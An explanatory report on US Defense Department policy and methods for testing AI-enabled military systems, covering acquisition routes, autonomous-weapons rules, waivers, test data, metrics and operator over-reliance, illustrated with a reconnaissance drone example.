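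Two guidebooks partly fill the gap, but they cover developmental testing and are not binding. The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, from the Department of Defense's research and engineering office, recommends early work on human-machine teaming, unexpected behaviour and whether users place the right amount of trust in the system. A September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) covers continuous testing, adversarial testing, assurance cases and runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the system as it operates and can step in when it behaves unsafely.

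### How duties differ by acquisition route

The Department of Defense buys through six "pathways", and its instruction varies operational testing by pathway. Manual 5000.101 applies to all six but adds no separate AI requirements for each.

| Route | What it is for | Main operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent capability | Needs that the department can meet in under two years | Testing tailored to the deployment decision, with an assessment after deployment |
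| Middle tier | Rapid prototyping and rapid fielding | An operational demonstration, which testers run like an initial operational test if the system is going straight into lasting use |
| Major capability | Large weapon programs | Assessments during development, then an initial operational test before full production |
| Software | A first delivery within a year of funding, then new capabilities at least annually | An operational assessment or an initial operational test for a release, depending on how critical it is |
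| Business systems | Software for administration | An assessment before limited deployment and an initial operational test before full deployment |
| Services | Work that contractors perform for the department | Testing only if the service affects military capability, mainly of cyber survivability and interoperability |

The acquisition route matters a great deal for an AI model that will keep changing. According to the instruction, follow-on testing should be "more dynamic" for AI-enabled systems, but such testing does not normally apply to urgent or middle-tier programs, the routes an army would most likely use to buy a small drone quickly. The program manager must still set triggers for new evaluations, but without a scheduled follow-on test, the army may have no money or range time for an evaluation when a trigger is met.

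On the software route, operational testers are supposed to work alongside developers and observe the tests of every increment, including those no one intends to deploy. This suits AI well, since the testers would already know the model when a new version arrived. But testers do this only "as resources allow". Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined this route because they doubted existing routes could keep pace with AI's changing data and models.

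The services route has a different weakness. If a company ran the drone's image analysis on its own computers and sold it as a service, the instruction would direct testers to concentrate on cyberattack and data exchange. They might then confirm that the pictures arrived securely without checking whether the marks were correct.

### Weapons that select their own targets

DoD Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Manual 5000.101 requires operational and live fire test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies.

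According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version added a decision flowchart and a working group to guide programs through the process, but no major new limits on development. The directive's best-known rule is that weapons must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving unclear what level is appropriate and who decides. This is also a practical problem for testers, who can't measure "appropriate" until someone with authority sets a threshold, such as operators stopping at least 95% of mistaken attacks in time.

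The reconnaissance drone is not an autonomous weapon, because it carries no weapon and an analyst checks its marks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued for a wider definition that would include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, if the army connected the drone to such software, the directive's reviews could extend to the whole chain. There is a good case for this, since a wrong mark can lead to deaths even if the weapon is an ordinary missile. But it would require many more reviews, some for software that plays only a small part in a decision.

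The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI did begin to initiate actions, tests of whether people notice its errors would matter even more, because a mistaken action would go ahead unless someone stopped it.

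President Trump ordered the department on 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as forthcoming on 24 July. There appears to be no public report since then that the department has reissued the directive, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the department revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public.

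### What statute requires and what the department can waive

A program office that wants to skip a test needs to know whether a statute or department policy requires it. Only Congress can change a statute, but the department can amend or waive its own rules.

| Requirement | Source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's approval of the plan before operational testing of a major program | Section 4171 | Congress, as it did for the alternative pathway |
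| DOT&E's independence and access to records | Section 139 | Congress |
| Live fire testing of a complete, combat-loaded system | Section 4172 | The Secretary of Defense, who must inform Congress and provide an alternative |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need |
| Criteria that trigger new testing during use | Instruction 5000.98 | The department |
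| Data cards, model cards, monitoring plans and attacks on the model | Manual 5000.101 | DOT&E, for exceptions on oversight-list programs; the department, by changing the manual |

A waiver can still leave a good deal of testing in place, as the live fire waiver does. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the program manager must explain why testing the complete system is impractical and compare the cost of doing so with that of an alternative. The alternative must combine tests of parts of the system with validated simulation and, where appropriate, combat data. DOT&E then certifies whether the alternative is adequate, and the Secretary sends the decision and the test strategy to the defence committees in Congress.

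Almost all the requirements specific to AI come from the manual and the instruction, so they have much weaker protection than requirements set by statute. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. If its power extends to test policy, the board could exempt a program from the model card, the monitoring plan and the test attacks on the model, but it could not exempt a major program from Section 4171. Some waivers will be sensible, since a rule may not suit a particular system and soldiers may need the equipment urgently. But the risk remains when a program skips the tests that would provide evidence about it, so it would help if each waiver named the missing evidence, the person who accepted the risk and an end date.

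The same strategy set a goal of deploying AI models within 30 days of their release, which is hard to reconcile with the usual schedule for operational tests. For programs on the oversight list, DOT&E must receive the final test plan at least 30 days before the test, unless the parties agree on a different schedule. A team that submitted its plan on the day a model was released could not start testing until the day the model was due to reach users. Testers could avoid this delay by getting advance approval for a standing plan and reusing it for each new version. They would still have to finish the tests within the 30 days, which is feasible for an automated comparison of answers but much harder for a field trial with soldiers.

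Congress has also relaxed the statutory rules. The alternative pathway it created in the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act still requires a test strategy, so the manual's list of what to include probably remains relevant. But DOT&E cannot delay a test on that pathway over a missing monitoring plan.

### Orders on testing since June 2026

Memorandum 11 is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI in national security, but it also requires "rigorous" testing. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Tests of the drone by day over farmland could therefore demonstrate reliability but not robustness. To demonstrate robustness, the army would also have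 to fly it at dusk or over snow, even if it had no plans to use it in those conditions.

Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a vendor updates a model without telling the government, earlier test results become unreliable, and testers may not realise that they need to test again. This requirement gives a program manager strong grounds to demand notice of every update and a fixed version for each test.

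The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation within 120 days, by 3 October. The White House assigned the work to the Secretary, through the Director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. DOT&E has no named role. The National Security Agency specialises in intelligence and communications security, so the methods may well be better at testing whether a model resists attack than whether a unit can do its job with it.

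The public may never see these methods. Officials had to submit them to the White House for review at suitable levels of classification, and the order allows publication only "where appropriate". Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed test of a drone's weaknesses could show an adversary how to fool it. But vendors who can't read a test can't prepare for it, and outsiders can't judge whether passing it means much. The memorandum also called for an AI test range, as part of a plan for computing resources, if Congress provides the money.

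Agencies must also revise all relevant policies to match the memorandum and review them every year. That should eventually include Manual 5000.101, though the memorandum does not name it or set a date for the revision.

Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a more recent memo on 28 September to speed up approvals of equipment that defends against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must use existing test results when another part of the department has already cleared the same configuration or use. They are to issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

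The memo is not specifically about AI, and its rules would save a lot of duplicated work for conventional equipment. They are riskier for equipment with a learned model. Two drone-detection systems can have identical radars and cameras but run models trained six months apart. If officials check only the hardware, they will count the two as the same system and accept results from a model no longer in use. Recording the model version and test location on the approval form would prevent most such mistakes with very little extra work.

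## Planning the test and building the test data

A test plan sets out which flights and photographs could show whether the drone does what the army needs. Department of Defense policy requires a plan, and three sets of guidance help testers write one. The department's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems has the most on data and models. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has more on choosing test conditions. That guidebook covers machines that act in the physical world on their own, not drones flown by soldiers, but most of its planning methods still apply. CDAO (2024) published four frameworks on the model, the people who use it, its integration into a larger system and its performance in operations.

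Testers usually go through the planning steps more than once, because early results reveal conditions and failures that nobody had listed.

### State the mission and the claims

The army needs to find hidden vehicles, with or without AI. The Department of Defense accordingly treats AI as a design choice, not a requirement. "The model recognises vehicles" is therefore a poor claim to test. The assurance case's claim about finding two thirds of the enemy's vehicles within 20 minutes is better because it specifies the user, the conditions, a time limit and a number, so a test could refute it.

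The army also needs a claim about mistakes, for example that at most one in fifty of the vehicles the analyst reports is civilian. Otherwise a unit could find two thirds of the enemy's vehicles by reporting every vehicle it sees, including civilian tractors. How the system does its job may matter too, as the Department of Defense points out for autonomous systems. For example, a drone could find every vehicle but fly so low that it gives away the unit's position.

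Claims that a system performs as well as a person are appealing but hard to test. If the army asks for a drone that finds vehicles "as well as a human", the testers have to know whether that means the best analyst or an average one, and whether the drone must match that person on average or on the hardest pictures. The Department of Defense lists these ambiguities and adds that human baselines vary widely. A tester who has to accept such a claim should at least name the comparison group and give it the same pictures and time limit as the drone.

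### List the operating conditions

The Department of Defense groups the conditions that can affect an autonomous system into weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and the behaviour of friendly forces. It estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Nobody can test them all, so testers have to choose the few conditions most likely to change the result.

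For the drone, soldiers can say which conditions are common, and intelligence staff can describe how the enemy hides its vehicles. The developer should know which conditions rarely appear in the training photographs. These rare conditions deserve priority, as the operational framework from the Department of Defense's CDAO suggests. The list should also name the conditions the army has decided to leave out, such as night and snow, so that no one later assumes a good result covers them.

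### Rank the failures and choose the depth of testing

The Department of Defense takes its approach to risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Testers map the hazards in the context of the mission, measure them, and report them so that leaders can manage them. The guidebook has no scale for deciding which hazard to test most. A simple method is to rank each failure by how serious its consequences would be and whether anyone would notice it in time. Probability also matters, but nobody knows it before testing.

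| Failure | Possible consequence | Would anyone notice in time? | Depth of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model marks a farm truck and the analyst accepts the mark | A strike kills civilians | Only the analyst, who is in a hurry | Many photographs of civilian vehicles, then flights with ordinary analysts |
| The model misses a vehicle under a net | Soldiers drive into an ambush | No; the analyst receives only marked pictures | Flights against soldiers who hide their vehicles, with more flights wherever the model does badly |
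| The drone attaches the wrong position to a picture | A strike hits the wrong place | Rarely | Flights over vehicles at surveyed positions |
| The model marks too many sheds | Reports reach the commander late | Yes; the queue grows | Stored photographs, then timed trials with analysts |
| The model draws its box slightly too large | Almost none | Yes | Stored photographs |

Missed vehicles are easy to rank too low because analysts can't complain about trucks the system never shows them. They will complain every day about sheds mistaken for vehicles, so a program that sets its priorities by user complaints would probably spend its flights on the wrong problem.

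The depth of a test means both how realistic it is and how many cases it covers. Testers can run thousands of stored photographs through the model in an hour, while a test flight against a unit that is trying to hide may take a day to organise. They use the ranking to decide where the slower tests are worth the time. Commanders, safety staff and lawyers should help to write the ranking, because the developer cannot know how many mistakes are acceptable on the mission.

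### Fix the metrics and the pass criteria

Most tests of a detection model report precision and recall. The calculation here counts whole pictures. A true positive is a picture with a military vehicle that the model marks, a false positive is a picture without one that it marks, and a false negative is a picture with one that it leaves unmarked.

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

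Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The false alarm rate is the share of pictures without a vehicle that the model marks anyway.

Suppose the drone's model has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and it is run on 10,000 pictures. Its precision still depends on how many of those pictures contain vehicles.

| | Half the pictures contain a vehicle | One picture in a hundred contains a vehicle |
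|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a vehicle | 5,000 | 100 |
| Of these, marked (90%) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Pictures without a vehicle | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, marked (5%) | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 4,500 / 4,750 = 95% | 90 / 585 = 15% |

The model is the same in both columns. A developer who tests it on a balanced set of photographs can honestly report a precision of 95%, and the analyst can honestly complain that about six marks in seven are wrong. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the share of pictures that contain a vehicle, then

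precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With one picture in a hundred containing a vehicle, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the marks to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. Showing a rate of 0.1% or less at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent pictures without a vehicle, even if the system raises no false alarms. A balanced test set of 2,000 pictures has only 1,000 without a vehicle, so test sets for rare targets need many more empty pictures.

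The developer can usually reduce false alarms by making the model mark a picture only when its confidence score is high, but the model will then miss more vehicles. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible confidence threshold, and someone has to choose which threshold to use. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose maker is paid for detecting attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, false alarms rise, and soldiers may end up with a detector they cannot use. Testers should therefore find out what the developer trained the model to maximise and what the contract rewards.

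Combined scores such as the popular F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), hide this choice. A model with 90% recall and 60% precision scores 0.72, and so does one with 60% recall and 90% precision. A unit worried about ambushes would want the higher recall, while a unit that sends a patrol to check everything the model marks might want the higher precision.

Averages can also hide the failure that matters most. If 85% of the test vehicles are in the open and the rest are under nets, a model that finds 98% of the first group and 45% of the second has an overall recall of 90%. The pass criteria should include a separate minimum for vehicles under nets, since missing them ranks near the top of the list of failures. The Department of Defense expects testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods.

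Testers want the evaluation criteria in writing before they see any results, but the Department of Defense warns that criteria set too early, in the request for proposals, can obstruct the trial and error that model development needs. The army can address both concerns by fixing its mission claims at the start and leaving the required recall and false alarm rate open until a prototype exists. It should then set those figures before anyone runs the model on the independent test data. None of the guides provides the figures, and they probably couldn't, because the right trade-off between missed vehicles and false alarms depends on the mission.

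### Secure access to data and models in the contract

Standard contract wording may not give testers the developer's data and model. According to the Department of Defense, default terms on "data" may not include the data used to train and test a model, and default terms on "software" may not include the model itself. The ordinary federal rules also presume that the government will generally not pay for data. An army that wants these things has to name them. For the drone, the list would include:

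- the training photographs and labels, with the place, date and flight of each
- the model, in a form that testers can run on their own photographs
- the objective the developer trained it to maximise, and its confidence threshold
- the test results of earlier versions
- recording equipment on the drone that logs what the model received and what it marked
- the right to run the drone's software in a government simulation.

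Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting their data, which may have cost them more than the code. The Department of Defense suggests inviting bids with different levels of data access and having testers estimate what each level is worth. Suppose a vendor asks $300,000 for access to its training photographs, and testers expect the access to save 30 flights at $15,000 each. Those flights would cost $450,000, so the access is worth buying. If the vendor refuses to give access, an index of the places, dates and flights covered by the photographs may be enough to check for overlap with the test data, and it reveals much less.

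Without access to the model, the army has to test the drone as a black box. Testers look for weaknesses common in learned models, such as large changes in output after small changes in input, and need more flights than they would with access to reach the same confidence.

### Build four separate datasets

Developers and testers divide the photographs into four datasets, each with its own purpose.

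| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The learning algorithm adjusts the model to fit these pictures | Developer |
| Validation | The developer compares settings and versions, and decides when to stop training | Developer |
| Test | The developer checks the finished model on pictures that played no part in training or validation | Developer |
| Independent test | Government testers check the developer's result | Government testers, who withhold it from the developer |

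Developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing. They often rotate the rest between training and validation. For example, they may split it into five parts, train on four, validate on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for validation. They then train the chosen model on all five parts before evaluating it on the test dataset.

The Department of Defense guidebook allows an independent test dataset to be another portion of the pictures the developer set aside. This is convenient but makes for a weak test, because the pictures come from the same cameras, seasons and fields as the training data, and the developer has already handled them. It would be much better for the army to take its own photographs over places where the developer has never flown.

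The army can also make its test pictures so different from the training pictures that the model fails and the testers learn almost nothing about why. Researchers have proposed several measures of this difference. One of them, set difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of condition combinations in one dataset that never occur in the other. If the test pictures contain 90 different pairs of conditions, such as wet soil with low sun, and 18 of those pairs are absent from the training pictures, the figure is 20%. Nobody has established what figure is best, and the Department of Defense expects the choice to depend heavily on expert judgement.

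An independent dataset for rare targets works best in two parts. The first contains ordinary pictures from ordinary flights and gives the false alarm rate. The second is rich in military vehicles, with enough under nets, under trees and in the open to measure recall in each condition. Testers can then use the formula to calculate the precision the analyst will see, given an estimate of how common vehicles will be. A single dataset in true proportions would need 100,000 pictures to include 1,000 with vehicles.

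The labels need as much care as the pictures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test pictures contain a vehicle, and the people labelling them mislabel 1% of the others as containing one. That adds 99 false entries to the 100 real ones. A model that finds 90% of vehicles will mark 90 of the real ones and about five of the false ones, so its measured recall will be 95 out of 199, or 48%. A second person should check every picture labelled as containing a vehicle, which takes little time because there are only 199.

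Developers increasingly add synthetic pictures, made with computer graphics or by altering photographs, to cover conditions that real photographs rarely show. A model trained on these pictures will work in the field only if the patterns it relies on also appear in real images, and usually neither the developer nor the tester knows which patterns those are. The Department of Defense advises comparing real and synthetic data statistically and checking whether the model performs differently on them. For the drone, the independent test dataset should consist of real photographs wherever the army can get them.

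### Look for leaks between the datasets

Data leaks when information about the test pictures reaches the model, or the people building it, before the test. The score then partly measures memory. Most leaks are accidents, and random splitting is a common cause. Suppose the developer has 10,000 photographs, made up of 100 nearly identical frames from each of 100 flights, and randomly puts 2,000 of them into the test dataset. Almost every test picture will have a near copy in the training data. The developer should instead assign whole flights, 80 to training and validation and 20 to testing.

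Some leaks are harder to spot. The same truck may appear in both the training and test data, photographed on different days, or the developer may make rotated copies of each picture before splitting the data. A model built from a publicly available one may have already learned from the public photographs that testers later use. Developers can also cause a leak by using the test data to choose between versions of a model. If a developer compares 50 versions on the same 200 test vehicles and reports the best score, luck inflates that score, as in the DASH 3 comparison. If every version had a true recall of 85%, the best could score about 90%.

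Government testers can cause this kind of leak themselves by sending the developer detailed results after each test. They can reduce the risk by reporting only totals, restricting the number of attempts and replacing some of the pictures each year. These limits also withhold information that would help the developer fix faults, so testers may want a separate set of pictures that they can share with the developer.

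Several checks can expose a leak:

- Testers split the data again by flight, place or date. If recall drops from 96% to 80%, the random split was probably flattering the model.
- Software searches for near copies across the datasets.
- Testers blank out the truck in each picture. A model that still marks the spot has learned the tyre tracks or the corner of the test range.
- Testers compare the developer's score with the score on the independent test dataset.

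A large drop on the independent data may be due to a leak or to the new pictures being harder. To tell which, testers need pictures from new flights over the same kind of ground and in the same light as the training pictures. If the score drops on these pictures too, they should suspect a leak.

### Cover the operating conditions

Suppose the testers vary five factors across the flights: terrain, light, concealment, jamming and the drone's height. With three levels of each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Flying each combination once, at four flights a day, would take about two months.

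Testers can save most of that time by requiring only that every level of each factor appear at least once with every level of every other factor. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 combinations to cover. Each flight covers ten of them, one for each pair, and the 12 flights below cover all 90.

| Flight | Ground | Light | Concealment | Jamming | Height |
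|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry field | Midday | None | None | Low |
| 2 | Dry field | Overcast | Trees | Heavy | Low |
| 3 | Wet soil | Midday | Trees | Brief | Low |
| 4 | Street | Low sun | Net | Brief | Low |
| 5 | Dry field | Low sun | Net | Brief | Medium |
| 6 | Wet soil | Overcast | Net | None | Medium |
| 7 | Street | Low sun | Trees | None | Medium |
| 8 | Wet soil | Midday | None | Heavy | Medium |
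| 9 | Wet soil | Low sun | None | Heavy | High |
| 10 | Street | Midday | Net | Heavy | High |
| 11 | Street | Overcast | None | Brief | High |
| 12 | Dry field | Overcast | Trees | None | High |

This is pairwise coverage, and it is very good at exposing faults that need only one or two conditions to appear, but it can miss a fault that needs three. For example, the table has no flight over wet soil in low sun with a net, so these flights will not reveal whether the model fails when a net casts long shadows on dark soil. The 12 flights can cover at most 120 of the 270 possible combinations of three levels from different factors.

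The flights also can't show how often the drone fails. Only four of them include nets, and by the zero-failure bound, four successes in four flights would support only a claim that the drone succeeds at least 47% of the time. The mix of conditions is also unrealistic, because a third of the flights involve wet soil and nobody expects that share in the war. Pairwise coverage is best early on, when testers want to find obvious faults cheaply.

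A designed experiment is better when testers want to know how much each condition matters. They choose and repeat flights so that they can separate the effect of nets, for example, from the effect of light, and then estimate the results for combinations they haven't flown. The Department of Defense makes this a central method for autonomous systems. In its earlier guidebook on AI, however, it warns that such experiments tend to overestimate how predictable a system is and to miss its worst behaviour, because the estimates assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested points and learned models often don't behave that way. Testers can follow both positions by using designed experiments to measure average performance and looking for the worst cases by other means.

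In adaptive sampling, testers use each result to choose the next run. If the model finds a truck with no camouflage net and misses one that is fully covered, they try covering half the truck, then a quarter or three quarters, and continue until they have narrowed down where the model starts to fail. This takes far fewer runs than testing every degree of cover. But a learned model may fail when 30% of the truck is covered, work at 40% and fail again at 50%, so testers should also try some points at random. As with red-teaming, the share of runs that fail doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in use, because testers choose the runs to search for failures.

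### Validate a simulation before counting its results

A simulation can run the model through far more conditions than the army could test in flight, including heavy jamming and other situations that are dangerous or hard to stage. The Department of Defense recommends running large batches of cheap simulations, then a small number of realistic tests in the conditions that the simulations show to be most informative. CDAO's operational framework was more cautious. The Department of Defense summarised it as finding that simulations were not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

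The cautious view is probably right about using simulations as proof, but the concern matters less when a simulation only helps to choose flights. If a simulated net defeats the model, the army can check the result with one real flight, and a false lead wastes a day. Testers should also fly in a few of the conditions where the simulation predicts easy success. Otherwise they would not find out if the simulated nets were easier to see through than real ones.

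Before a simulated success can count as evidence, testers have to show that the simulation predicts reality. For the drone they could proceed as follows:

1. State what the simulation is for, such as estimating recall under different nets. The department accredits a simulation for a specific use, and one that is good enough for training pilots may be useless here.
2. Run the drone's actual software on its actual type of processor, with realistic blur, noise and delays. The Department of Defense warns that any substitute may hide important failures.
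3. Select real flights across the conditions and record the simulation's predictions before the drone takes off.
4. Compare the predictions with the results for each condition and each vehicle.
5. Correct the simulation, repeat the simulated runs that depended on the error, and check the new version against flights that played no part in the correction.
6. Write down the range of conditions in which the predictions held.

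Comparing results vehicle by vehicle matters because totals can match by chance. Suppose the real drone and the simulated one each find 80 of the same 100 vehicles, but only 64 vehicles are found by both. Two unrelated sets of 80 would share 64 vehicles on average, so the simulation is no better than chance at predicting which vehicles the real drone will find, and it would be no use for choosing where to fly next.

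A small number of flights can't validate a simulation very precisely. If a drone succeeds on 16 of 20 real flights, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That result would be consistent with both a simulation that predicted 60% and one that predicted 90%.

Statistical methods cannot make up for a complete lack of real flights in a given condition. The Department of Defense acknowledges that validation cannot extend to such conditions when a system's behaviour may change abruptly. If the army has never flown the drone under heavy jamming, a simulated failure there is still a good reason to investigate, but a simulated success should be treated as very weak evidence that the drone will work.

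## Running the operational test and judging the result

An operational test of the drone might take three weeks and involve two companies of soldiers, one using the drone and one hiding from it. Few armies could afford to run it twice, so the testers hold a readiness review before anyone travels to the range.

### Check that the system is ready

Under the Department of Defense instruction, reviewers go through earlier test results, the remaining technical risks, safety certifications, contingency plans and the entrance criteria in the test strategy. Entrance criteria are conditions that the system must meet before the test begins. For the drone, they might include at least 85% recall on the independent photographs and completed training for analysts. If the model still misses half of the netted vehicles in stored photographs, a three-week field test would be expensive and would mostly confirm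 a known fault.

The review also covers which earlier results still count. The instruction requires a formal process for scoring data from developmental testing, including re-examining data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. Twelve successful flights with an old version of the model might no longer count after such a change.

The testers then freeze the software. On the first morning and every evening, they can compute a checksum of the model file on each drone, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They should also record the confidence threshold, because moving it changes the number of marks even when the model stays the same. If a dangerous fault forces an update halfway through, they should analyse the flights before the update separately from those after it.

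For programs on the oversight list, DOT&E must agree to any change in the approved plan. If the test lead can't reach DOT&E's representatives in time, the changed event may go ahead, but the lead has to record and sign the change and inform DOT&E as soon as possible.

### Make the conditions realistic

The test needs ordinary analysts, because one who spent six months helping the engineers would know that the model often marks hay bales by mistake, and would do better than a newcomer. Analysts in the test can telephone the company for help if deployed units will be able to.

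Analysts also need a realistic amount of other work. In the field, the same soldier may have to answer the radio and write reports after little sleep. A test in which the analyst only checks marks would probably overstate how many vehicles the unit finds.

The drone's radio operates among signals from other units and enemy jammers. The instruction requires operational tests to include the other systems a unit relies on, and to evaluate how poor connections between them affect the mission. Test ranges can't always reproduce these conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommended buying more radio emitters, and more kinds of them, to match the density of signals on a modern battlefield.

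Soldiers playing the enemy should have an aim, such as keeping their vehicles hidden until noon, and the freedom to choose how to achieve it. But the testers also need some control so they can compare flights over netted and uncovered vehicles. They can draw lots each day to decide whether the enemy uses nets, and leave movement, decoys and the timing of jamming to its commander. They draw lots because the opposing soldiers learn during the test. If all the flights over nets came in the last week, nobody could tell whether the drone had failed because of the nets or because the enemy had learned when it flew.

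Safety rules also limit how realistic a test can be. CNAS recommended that test safety policies account for the different risk to human life when a system carries no crew. For example, an army could test a drone under heavy jamming despite a fairly high chance of losing it, as long as nobody is underneath it.

### Record what the operator saw and did

A list of the unit's final reports would reveal that it missed a truck, but not why. The model may never have marked the truck, the radio may have lost the picture, or the analyst may have rejected a correct mark. To tell these apart, testers need more than the raw pictures and the true positions of the vehicles. They also need:

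- the pictures as they reached the analyst
- every mark, with its time and confidence score
- a recording of the analyst's screen and every click
- the reports the commander received and what the commander did with them.

All the clocks have to agree, or the analyst may appear to have reported a truck before its picture arrived.

Suppose the unit misses 100 vehicles during the test. According to the records, the model failed to mark 40 of them, the radio lost 15, 35 were still in the queue when time ran out, and the analysts rejected 10. A model that marked every vehicle but made the same false marks could have recovered at most 40 of the 100, and some of those would also have been left in the queue. The army might gain more from a second analyst or a model with fewer false marks than from a model that misses fewer vehicles.

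Workload is harder to log. According to DOT&E, surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Testers should ask the same questions at the end of every shift, while the analysts still remember it. The Department of Defense manual on AI also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, but the workload measure it lists is how much work the system can handle. A test team that relied on that measure alone could record how many pictures the drone processes in an hour without learning whether the analyst can keep up.

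Under the department's instruction, a test is not complete if the team loses or fails to collect required data, unless DOT&E waives the requirement. Testers should therefore check the recordings every evening, while they can still repeat a flight.

### Compare people, the model and both together

A test of analysts working with the model can show whether the unit meets the army's claims, but not whether the model helped, because the analysts might have done just as well without it. The manual requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team but sets no baseline of people working without the model.

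In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, invited proposals for a system to test AI models, according to Peck in Military Times. The system must let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance with people alone, AI alone and both together, including when the network is failing.

For the drone, the analyst-alone trial would have analysts search all the pictures without any marks. In the model-alone trial, every mark would go straight to the commander. This trial would show how much the analysts contribute, although the army would never use the drone that way. In the combined trial, analysts would check the marks in order of confidence score, so most of the real vehicles would be near the top of the queue. Each analyst would work with the model on some flights and without it on others, and half would start with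 the model. The results below are invented and assume 20 missions, each with 20 enemy vehicles and a 20-minute limit.

| Measure | Analysts alone | Model alone | Analysts with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles reported in time, out of 400 | 160 (40%) | 360 (90%) | 280 (70%) |
| Wrong reports | 4 | 1,200 | 30 |
| Share of all reports that were wrong | 2% | 77% | 10% |
| Typical time to a correct report | 11 minutes | A few seconds | 6 minutes |
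| Analysts' rating of their workload, out of 100 | 71 | None | 58 |

The model clearly helps the analysts spot vehicles, and they find working with it less tiring than searching alone. But the share of reports that are wrong rises from 2% to 10%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the wrong reports are civilian vehicles rather than objects such as sheds and hay bales. The army claimed that at most one in fifty reported vehicles would be civilian, so with 310 reports, the unit fails if seven or more of the 30 wrong ones are civilian vehicles.

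Comparing the unit's performance with and without the model takes few extra flights, because testers can replay the same recorded pictures to different analysts. But the enemy in a recording can't react to what the unit does, so testers should also run some missions live, both with and without the model.

The headline figures from the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment compared the software's plans with people's plans. To judge the team of officers and software, the Air Force would also need to score the plans that officers chose after seeing the software's suggestions.

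### How often analysts accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. War on the Rocks called it well documented and argued that AI models which produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may encourage it. Deference probably depends on the screen, the training, the time pressure and how often the model has been right before, so a rate measured on another task would be a poor guide to the drone. Testers have to measure the rate with the army's own analysts.

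Two rates are useful:

over-reliance = wrong marks accepted / wrong marks checked

under-reliance = correct marks rejected / correct marks checked

In the combined trial, the analysts had time to check 800 marks, of which 320 were correct and 480 were wrong. They accepted 30 of the wrong ones and rejected 40 of the correct ones, so over-reliance was about 6% and under-reliance 12.5%. Accepting 6% of the wrong marks was enough to make a tenth of the unit's reports wrong, because the analysts checked more wrong marks than correct ones.

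Some of those 30 mistakes may have had nothing to do with the model, because a tractor under a tarpaulin can look like a military truck to anyone. To estimate how many the model's marks caused, testers can ask other analysts to judge the same 480 objects without the marks. If these analysts mistake 10 objects for military vehicles, the marks probably account for the other 20 mistakes, or about four percentage points of over-reliance.

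The precision of the estimate depends on the number of analysts as well as the number of marks. If all 480 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for over-reliance would be about 4% to 9%. But some analysts may be more trusting than others, which would make decisions by the same analyst correlated. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per analyst and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same analyst. With 12 analysts and a correlation of 0.1, the 480 decisions are equivalent to about 98 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 3% to 13%. With four analysts and the same correlation, they are equivalent to only about 37.

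Over-reliance is harder to measure when a model is very accurate, because analysts see few wrong marks. Showing that they accept at most 5% of wrong marks requires them to see 59 and accept none, by the same formula as for flights without a failure. If one mark in 100 is wrong, an analyst would have to check about 5,900 marks, which takes 49 hours at half a minute each. Testers can plant wrong marks so that one in ten is wrong, and finish in about five hours. However, analysts who see frequent errors are likely to become more careful, so the result will probably understate over-reliance in real use. It would be sensible to run at least a few long shifts with errors as rare as in the field.

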